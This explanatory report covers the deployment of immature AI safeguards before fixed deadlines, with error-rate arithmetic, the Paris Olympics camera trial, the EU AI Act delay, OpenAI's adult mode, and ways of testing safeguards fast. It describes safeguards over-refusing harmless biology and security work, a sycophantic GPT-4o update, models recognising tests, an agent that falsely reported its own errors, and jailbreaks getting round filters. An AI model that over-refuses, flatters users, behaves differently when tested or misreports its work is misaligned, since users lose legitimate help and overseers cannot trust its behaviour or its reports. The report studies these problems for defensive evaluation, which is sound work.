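# Deploying Immature AI Safety Tools Before Fixed Deadlines

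## Safety tools, their errors and the dates they must meet

AI safety tools, also called safeguards, are the monitors, classifiers, labels, age checks and evaluations that companies and public bodies use to prevent or reveal harm. Some protect an AI system, such as a chatbot, from misuse. Others use AI to look for problems elsewhere, such as in video feeds or online posts. Organizations often deploy these tools before knowing how well the tools work, because an election, a product launch or a legal deadline arrives before they can finish testing.

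France tested image-recognition software on live security-camera footage at the 2024 Paris Olympics. A law of May 2023 and a subsequent decree allowed police and transport operators to use the software on a trial basis to detect eight kinds of situation, including abandoned objects, weapons and people entering forbidden zones. Operators had about four months to calibrate it before the Games, according to the official evaluation, the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025). They calibrated it in fine weather, but the Games opened in bad weather, which made detection worse, and operators had to switch some cameras off for a time. During the Olympics, the national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture, puddles or reflections for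 luggage. Another 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment, and SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant. Intrusion alerts were considerably more accurate, with about a quarter false across six events.

### What the tools do, and what makes one immature

A monitor checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments, explains that developers of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can monitor the user's prompts, the model's internal computations, its outputs or the hardware.

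A classifier sorts items into kinds. An email spam filter, for example, gives each message a score and moves the message out of the inbox if the score is above a set level, called the threshold. Anthropic runs classifiers that do a similar job on requests to its model Claude Fable 5. Monitors and classifiers overlap, since many monitors are classifiers that run continuously.

An evaluation is a test that people run on a system, usually before release, to learn what it can do and how it behaves. It informs a decision but doesn't block anything by itself, and it can easily miss problems the testers did not think to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and wrote that it had not caught the problem before launch.

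Developers usually stack several tools so that one can stop a harm that another lets through. This is sensible, but it also tempts them to add tools that nobody has properly tested.

A tool is immature if people deploy it before they know its error rates in the conditions where it will work, or before they know that those rates are acceptable. The Olympic software fits this description. Its results on site differed from those in the laboratory because camera height, light, crowds and extra furniture affected detection. Hardly anyone measured its misses, because that requires a person to watch all the footage and compare what they see with what the software detected, and operators rarely had the staff. The Paris police ran no such check until the Comité d’évaluation asked for one at a single site.

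A person whom a tool wrongly flags also needs an appeal route that can correct the mistake soon enough to be useful. A flagged item needs a fallback short of refusal, such as sending a request to a weaker model or to a human reviewer. Without either, every mistaken block is final. The French trial did have a fallback, because the law barred any individual decision based on the software alone, and video operators checked alerts before anyone acted on them. But human reviewers can check only so many alerts. At the Cannes film festival, where the town tested a different company's product, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff checked 25,639 of them, and none of those required an officer to go and look.

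### Two errors and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless item that a tool flags or blocks. A false negative is a harmful item that it misses. The matching rates are the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, and the catch rate, which is the share of harmful items that it flags. (Papers also call the catch rate recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate.)

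Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A moderator can't work it out from the catch rate and false-positive rate alone, because it also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. For example, a tool with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% might screen 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
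| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 585 items and only 90 of them are harmful, so its precision is about 15%. A reviewer sees more than five false alarms for every true one. In general, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Precision is low because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. The tool wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases, or 495, and correctly flags 90% of the 100 harmful cases, or 90. To raise precision to 50% without catching fewer harmful cases, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

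Test results can hide all of this. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless items, the same tool has a precision of about 95%. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-moderation service, warns that precision on such a balanced set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags moderators will see when harm is rare. Its remedy is to recalculate precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Accuracy is even less useful. The tool in the table classifies about 95% of the items correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would get about 99% right.

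The base rate can also be far below 1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. With 1,000 attacks in 100,000 interactions, its precision is 47.6%. With 100 attacks, precision drops to 8.3%, and the false-positive rate has to fall tenfold to restore it. The paper suggests that it is easier to run the check only at high-stakes moments, such as large bank transfers, because attacks make up a larger share of those.

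Doctors have long known the same problem from screening for rare diseases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines this problem in predictions of violence and finds that the major validation studies of pretrial risk scores rarely report precision at the threshold courts would use. They typically report how well the scores rank people, a measure that stays the same however rare violence is.

In the French figures, 168 of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false, so precision was 38%, or 8% if only the 21 relevant alerts count. The evaluation committee wrote of "62% false positives", but that is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would also require a count of all the harmless objects that appeared on camera and correctly triggered no alert.

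Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm but also flags more harmless items. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) states that "any monitor catches more by flagging more", so a catch rate means little without the false-positive rate. If a lower threshold raised the catch rate in the table to 95% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the tool would catch five more harmful items but raise 495 more false alarms. For monitors that score a conversation at every step, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if any step of a safe conversation sets the monitor off, so a longer conversation gives the monitor more chances to be wrong.

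A high alert threshold can also mislead people. The Paris transport operator RATP set the speed that counted as a crowd movement so high that the software raised no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics. It therefore raised no false alarms of that kind, but the lack of alerts doesn't show whether the software would have detected a stampede.

### Three kinds of date

A fixed deadline is a date that the people building a tool did not choose and cannot change on their own. How fixed it is depends on who can change it.

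Election dates almost never change, and a detector of AI-generated content that is ready a week after the vote is too late to help. Companies therefore plan their work around polling day. Before the US midterms of November 2026, Google's head of trust and safety set out the company's measures on September 9 in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) records that OpenAI was still adding to its own measures on October 20. People want detectors at such times, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that these classifiers may be unreliable and that their performance varies between media such as text and images.

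A fixed date does not by itself explain a short test, though. The Olympics' dates were about as fixed as an election's, and Paris was chosen as host in September 2017. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank, asked why the government had waited until December 2022 to start a fast-track procedure for the bill. By then, more than five of the seven years had passed. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, discussing the 2030 Winter Games, said that all the feedback from 2024 showed the time had been too short, and that the same thing would happen again without earlier preparation.

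Product launch dates are different because the company can move them, though its safety team usually cannot. In 2024 OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet the launch date, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal adds that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Both accounts rest on the same reporting, much of it from anonymous sources. OpenAI said it "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. A member of its preparedness team called the compressed week "not the best way to do it".

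Outside testers have even less say. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. Companies grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said that as a result "you have to stay on their good side". This makes it hard for testers to demand a delay.

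Legislators sometimes move legal dates, even though these look the firmest on paper. The UK and Australia set such dates for the age checks they require. In France, the 2023 law allowed the video trial to run until March 31, 2025. That date was later moved to December 31, 2027, and the government proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to extend it to the end of 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology works. According to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, a security law that the Constitutional Council largely upheld in summer 2026 also includes AI video surveillance.

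The original French trial was a provisional approval, meaning permission to use an unproven tool on stated conditions, with monitoring and either an end date or a rule for withdrawal. It ended inconclusively. In *Rapport d'information*, their report to the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and favoured more time. There is a reasonable case for this, since all four users of the system praised it and wanted at least an extension. Their results also improved over the months. The software could not learn during use, but the staff got better at placing cameras and choosing settings, which they probably could not have learned in a laboratory. But a trial that gets a new end date each time the evidence falls short starts to look permanent.

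### Blocking too much and protecting too little

Overblocking means restricting legitimate content or users on a significant scale. It can result from error or from deliberate caution. Developers sometimes set a classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. To users, being blocked by a safety margin feels the same as being blocked by mistake.

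In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer who blogs as ./techtipsy describes how Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, found a security flaw in the engineer's own product and had begun to fix it when a safeguard stopped the work. Engineers can apply for an exemption, but they have to show identity documents, give up any special terms on data retention and wait several business days for a decision, which may be a refusal. One angry post cannot establish the scale of the problem, but it does show that an exemption process that takes days is little help when a flaw needs fixing the same day.

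False positives also affect some groups more than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that safety classifiers often wrongly flag content related to marginalised groups. The Olympic software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

Safety theater is a measure that makes people feel or look protected but does little to protect them. It can cause harm when people drop their own precautions because they wrongly believe a tool is protecting them. Distinguishing it from a weak but useful tool requires evidence about outcomes, which a long list of blocked items does not provide.

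A tool that blocks too much may still fail to protect people. The engineer's complaint points to one reason: criminals can use freely downloadable models from which someone has stripped the safeguards, while honest users wait for approval. Another is that the detector may be poor. At the Cannes festival, the gun detector raised alarms over outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and it missed guns that police officers were wearing close to the body. Changing the threshold can't fix such a detector, because it only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Wintics, the company that supplied the Paris operators, had decided not to offer gun detection because it did not think its software was good enough.

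Cannes got better results at its Christmas market, with lower cameras, more time to prepare and closer work with the supplier. The software now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns. The only alert that sent officers to the scene was triggered by a blunt katana that somebody had won at the funfair.

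## Deciding whether the date can move or the release can shrink

The Cannes software improved once its operators had more time to prepare. A team with an unready tool should therefore find out early whether it can get more time or release a smaller version on the original date.

Whether the date can move depends partly on who set it. A company can move its own launch, but to change a date in EU law, the European Commission must propose the change and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree. The team also needs to know exactly what is due, which is often less than people assume. A law may set different dates for different duties, and a company can usually launch a product without every planned feature. It matters, too, whether the thing due is a risky product or a protection against an existing risk. A company that postpones a risky product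 postpones the risk, but if legislators postpone a safety requirement, the products it would have covered stay on sale.

A company that launches late loses sales, and one that misses a legal deadline risks a fine. But if it launches on time with a poor tool, much of the harm falls on other people, such as teenagers who see what the tool should have blocked, or adults whom it wrongly locks out. These people rarely have a say over the date, so a company that considers only the harm to itself will tend to launch too early.

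### Delaying, shrinking or going ahead

Delay works best when the team knows what work is left and can wait to address the risk. It works badly when the tool would already prevent some harm, because that harm continues during the delay.

Releasing to fewer people limits the damage from mistakes and still produces evidence from real use. EU law provides for this both in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, and in real-world trials outside them. But a small release reveals little about rare harms. If a tool fails dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations will probably show no dangerous failures. Early users may also differ from later ones, particularly if they volunteered.

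Releasing fewer features makes sense when most of the risk comes from one part of the product that the company can leave out. OpenAI planned to do this with erotic content in ChatGPT, allowing text at first but not images, voice or video.

Going ahead is the only option left if the date can't move and nothing can be cut. It can also be the best option if the tool does more good than harm from the start and the team can learn from real use, as the French camera operators did. But the team may call a launch a learning exercise without deciding what it needs to learn or what result would make it stop.

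### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets heavy requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education, biometrics and migration. Others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

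For stand-alone systems, these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days before that date, on July 27, moved the start to December 2, 2027. AI in regulated products got 12 more months instead of 16, until August 2, 2028, because its original date was already a year later, as Forkast notes.

The main reason for moving the date was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn general requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, into specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, companies would have had to evaluate their systems with no agreed method and few qualified assessors to check the results. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cite late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities,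 and conclude that keeping the date did not justify the extra costs.

This is a good argument for some delay, since an evaluation against criteria that a company made up for itself may show very little, but it is a weaker argument for moving all the core high-risk duties together. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain obligations, such as transparency, and to keep delays as short as possible. In the full opinion, which Romania's data protection authority published, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective". Legislators postponed the core high-risk duties as a block, but kept August 2, 2026 for the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and gave providers of existing AI content generators until December 2 to start marking the output.

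They also had to decide whether to tie the new date to the standards. Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply, and AI in products a year, once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available. The proposal also set final dates in case the confirmation never came. The Council and the Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had warned that businesses would face "a moving target". The data protection authorities also asked whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

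Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they take effect even if the standards aren't ready. In August 2026 the Software Improvement Group wrote that the standards were expected in late 2026 at the earliest. That leaves companies about a year to apply them if there are no further delays. The Commission is also late with its register of high-risk systems, which it now expects to open only in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026) in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*.

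#### The case for keeping the date

EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which 52 organizations and academics signed, called industry "mainly responsible" for the slow progress on standards. If that is right, the postponement rewarded companies for holding up the work and gave them a reason to do it again. The letter doesn't show how much of the slow progress was industry's fault, though, and the Commission missed its own deadline for issuing guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

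In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, 40 groups also objected in April 2026 that the Commission had produced no impact assessment. They wrote that the changes would leave people without timely protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools. The lack of an assessment seems a serious gap. The regulation gives reasons for expecting higher compliance costs if the date stayed, but a fair comparison also needs an estimate of the harm the duties would have prevented during the 16-month delay.

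Some of that protection will never take effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties start. These systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For example, a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first sale under the old date, but under the new one the same model can stay on sale after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The data protection authorities warned that the delay would leave more systems outside the rules in this way, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

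The website Shadow AI Watch describes the result as a "race to market", because companies can avoid the duties by launching early. The effect depends on how often developers redesign their products. AI systems change quickly, so many exemptions may not last long. But the rule gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a significant change would make it safer.

#### Firms that had prepared

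The old date had shaped companies' plans for more than a year. Melville (2026), who heads marketing at Veraify, writes in *Everyone read 'EU Delays AI Act' wrong, here's the actual timeline* that it drove budgets, product plans and the attention of boards. On May 4, 2026, Tech Jack Solutions was still telling readers that the August deadline was "real, confirmed, and not moving". Three days later, negotiators agreed to move it, which The Brussels Times reported under the headline *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

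A firm that had prepared on time had therefore paid for work that its competitors could now put off. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Phased Compliance Trap* points out that such firms get no market reward if their rivals have 16 more months before enforcement. The money was not wasted, because the duties have hardly changed. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies not to use the extension as a reason to delay, because risk management and documentation take a long time to build. ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* reports that many in industry welcomed the new dates anyway.

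The greater harm from postponing may come later, because companies have now seen the EU agree to move a major deadline less than three months beforehand. That gives them less reason to prepare early for December 2027, and if many of them wait, legislators will face the same pressure to postpone again.

### OpenAI holds back adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults from December. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. OpenAI later moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then in early March postponed it again without setting a new date. No law or outside event required the feature, so the company could keep postponing it.

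An adult mode needs some way to tell adults from minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, and patterns of use over time. If it estimates that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when it is unsure of someone's age.

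This predictor was already running while OpenAI was deciding about adult mode. One reason the company gave for deploying it was that real use shows which signals improve accuracy.

#### Minors classed as adults, and adults classed as minors

The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. Not all of them would look for erotic content, and "at times" suggests that the rate varied, but even a tenth of that number would be more than a million minors.

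The predictor also makes the opposite mistake of placing adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes several such cases. These adults can appeal through their account settings by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI calls this fast and simple, but some users saw it as an invasion of privacy because they had to submit a picture of their face to correct the predictor's mistake.

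Some of these mistakes follow from OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer settings when in doubt. Doing so at lower levels of doubt would reduce the 12% figure but put more adults in teen mode, so the figure is hard to judge without the share of adults the system misclassified at the same threshold.

The same error rate can also be acceptable for one purpose and too high for another. If the predictor currently mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teenager gets the standard version of ChatGPT, much as before the predictor existed, so the mistake does little new harm. With adult mode, the same mistake would give that 15-year-old access to erotic chats that ChatGPT currently offers to nobody. So it was reasonable for OpenAI to keep using the predictor for extra protection while holding back adult mode, which would have relied on it to keep minors out.

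#### Why OpenAI waited, and what happened next

The error rate was probably not the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI faced other problems and a perfect age check would solve few of them. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed adult mode at a briefing in January. The members expected minors to get around any protection and feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Employees worried about compulsive use, and the company was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved children or a lack of consent.

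OpenAI said that it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical challenges also played a part. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The reported error measurement gave the company a good reason to stop, but it was probably not the only reason.

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded its use of the predictor. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI was applying it to every user it could identify as under 18.

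Detecting minors helps only if the version they get is safer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that in October the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that the promised guardrails were not working properly. Detection errors and guardrail failures compound. If a predictor recognised 88% of minors and their version blocked 80% of what it should, the extra protection would work for only about 70% of minors' unsuitable requests.

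### What the two delays cost

The EU moved its date because companies and assessors lacked the standards for measuring whether a system was good enough. OpenAI had measured its age check, and the result looked bad. More time helps the EU only if somebody finishes the standards, and it helps OpenAI only if the developers can reduce the error or find a different way to check age.

The two delays also burdened different people. OpenAI gave up some of the growth and revenue that Altman had reportedly suggested erotic content would bring, and adults who wanted the feature went without it, but so did minors whom the predictor had misclassified as adults. In the EU, companies gained time, while job applicants, pupils and others whom high-risk systems assess will wait at least 16 months longer for the new protections. Those protections may never apply to systems that reach the market in the meantime.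 The EU therefore needed a stronger justification for its delay than OpenAI did, and without an impact assessment it is harder to know whether it had one.

Neither the EU nor OpenAI publicly tied the end of its delay to evidence that the problem was solved. The EU's rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, and OpenAI has not announced an error rate at which it would launch adult mode. The Commission's rejected proposal was better in this respect because it combined a test of readiness with a final date. OpenAI could similarly publish the highest share of minors it would accept misclassifying, and of adults it would accept putting in teen mode, before it sets another launch date.

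## Testing a safeguard with days or weeks left

A few days of testing can reveal big faults, such as a classifier that blocks most harmless questions on some subject or a monitor that nobody connected properly, but can't show that mistakes are very rare or that a determined attacker will fail. It therefore makes sense to look for big faults first. The team can test the tool on harmless items that resemble harmful ones, then on known harmful items, and then on real traffic without letting it act.

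### How little time testers get

OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o in May 2024 was better prepared than its length suggests. The team started dry runs a few weeks earlier and booked human evaluators in several cities, according to the Washington Post story in the Sun Journal. It also agreed with the company's leaders that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was a good idea because it allowed a bad result to change what the company launched without moving the date. A member of the preparedness team said that one week was enough to complete the tests, and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

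In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), which relays the same report, adds that GPT-4's testers found worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the new schedule "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the work.

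That reply is partly right. A script can put thousands of questions to a classifier far faster than people can, so automation largely solves the problem of sample size. It helps much less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about, and finding such dangers may be what took GPT-4's testers two months.

Outside testers often can't make full use of automation. In July 2026, they told Axios that they work through shared, usage-capped connections, which stop them from running large tests in the few days they get. Models are also learning to recognise tests, so a model that behaves well in testing may not do so after release. This is a bigger problem when testing the model itself than when testing a separate classifier, which only scores the text it receives. Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, which would give them more time.

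### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester gives a classifier n harmless items and it flags none of them. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well for more than about 30 items. Below that, the exact formula is better, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small medical trials. Drug-safety specialists use the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

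| Harmless items tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate | Chance of at least one flag if the true rate is 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 18% | 14% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With 45 clean results, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of nearly 7%, and the exact formula gives 6.4%. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a classifier with that record could still block more than 60,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one of those trials produces a false positive, the tester needs about 4,750 in total to support the same conclusion. The same arithmetic applies to misses when the test items are harmful.

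Small samples can still be enough to answer coarse questions. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If researchers gave seven patients a protective treatment and none lost any hearing, they could conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31%, but not that the treatment prevents hearing loss.

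These bounds are valid only if the items are independent and typical of what the tool will meet in use. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions. The bounds also depend on somebody noticing any errors that occur. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

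### Harmless items near the boundary

Harmless requests are a good place to start testing because the team doesn't need dangerous material or specialist testers. Most real requests are harmless, so a serious fault in how the safeguard handles them will affect many people, and it usually shows up quickly.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an anonymous tester's June 2026 test of the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, and divided them into three bands. The first had no plausible connection to danger, the second was ordinary coursework close to biology and chemistry risks, and the third covered subjects the tester expected the classifiers to target.

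| Band | Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---:|
| Far from danger | High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Ordinary coursework near the boundary | High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| | College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| | College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Expected targets | Virology | 11 of 15 |
| | Computer security | 0 of 15 |

The tester asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same 120 questions in the same way, and it answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers therefore very likely caused the blocks, rather than the questions or the testing software.

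Fifteen biology questions were enough to expose the problem. The classifiers blocked all of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes. If the classifiers had blocked only 80% of such questions, the chance of their blocking all 15 would have been under 4%, so the true rate was probably higher. A team doesn't need 3,000 trials to detect a problem this large, whether the cause is a bug or a very cautious setting.

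The clean results are much weaker evidence. The true rate could be as high as 6.4% for the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and as high as 18% for the 15 on computer security. The tester also gives too much weight to the finding that the classifiers blocked biology more often than virology. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

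The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects the tester chose. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right because most sessions are not about biology.

The test had other limits. The tester used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and ran them only in Claude Code, at one point in time. Exam questions that ask for a single-letter reply are not much like real conversations. The test also included no harmful requests, so it can't show how many the classifiers would catch. Anthropic blocked biology deliberately and has since replaced that classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so these rates describe an old version.

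The test did show, though, that the fallback could fail. Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, but the tester got an error message instead. The tester warns that one such error can stop the whole session in a system where one AI agent delegates work to others. This is a reason to check what happens after a flag as well as how often flags occur.

#### Choosing questions that are hard enough

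Easy questions can make a classifier look much better than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes an earlier system that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A team that had tested only on MMLU would have seen little wrong, but working chemists would often have had harmless questions flagged.

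*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a similar problem in detectors that read a model's internal activity. They rarely blocked harmless requests on one standard benchmark, but at the same thresholds the main detectors blocked most harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. The test items therefore need to come from people who will use the product for harmless work on such topics.

Security staff are an obvious group to ask. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, it tried to analyse the attack with US companies' models. The models' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to TechCentral.ie, and it used a model on its own machines instead. Spending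 a day pasting old attack logs into the product before launch would probably have revealed this problem.

Teams should also test all the layers together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts and found false-refusal rates between 8% and 39%. A stack of safeguards refused 83%. Estimates from 100 prompts are still rough (the 95% interval for the safeguard that refused 39% runs from 30% to 49%), but they are precise enough to justify rejecting a product that refuses around four in five harmless requests.

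### Known harmful items

The next step is to test whether the tool catches what it should. Past incidents and known attack methods are the quickest source of test items, but the team should withhold some of the items from the people building the tool.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent system that sometimes turned its own internal errors into convincing false reports. Wu, an independent researcher, built the monitor's first stage from five rules based on past incidents. That stage caught all six known cases in the test set and none of the four new ones. With only four new cases, the true catch rate for new kinds of failure could still be as high as 53%. But the perfect score on known cases mostly shows that the rules do what Wu wrote them to do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers reduced this problem by testing on attacks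 from people whose work they had kept entirely out of the training data.

Wu also switched off the relevant rule for each known case and checked that the monitor then missed the case. This test takes little effort and shows whether the monitor needs the rule to catch the case. Wu had good reason to run it, because the same system had once spent months running 67 checks that executed empty strings.

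The 3/n rule doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't pick their attempts at random. They keep trying until something works and then use it again. Companies therefore hire red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They often report how many hours the testing took, but the testers' skill matters too. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of outside testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on almost any request. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within "a brief initial testing window".

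*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also reports that about 198,000 attempts against its final system turned up one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. A one-day test might well have missed it. An attacker who learns of the vulnerability needs no other, so a rate of one in 198,000 is less reassuring here than it would be for random errors. With a week left, a team can use red-teaming to find and fix holes, but it shouldn't present a week without findings as proof that no holes remain.

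### With the safeguards on and off

When a protected model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the safeguard or from the model itself. A team that doesn't distinguish between the two can easily overestimate the safeguard's effect.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured what share of refusals came from a text filter placed in front of two models that accept images. In one setup, the attack was inside an image and the filter received only a placeholder, so it accounted for none of the refusals. In another, the filter received the encoded attack as a user would send it. For one model and one encoding, it blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused another 34, so the filter accounted for 45% of the refusals. When the filter instead received the plain request behind the attack, its share rose to 99%. A normal results table would describe all three setups in the same way.

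This matters when the company changes the model. If a team credits the filter with all 62 refusals and then moves it to a model that refuses less often, the team could lose more than half of the protection. The same check is useful for harmless prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the unprotected model refused 8% of the harmless prompts, so the safeguards did not cause those refusals.

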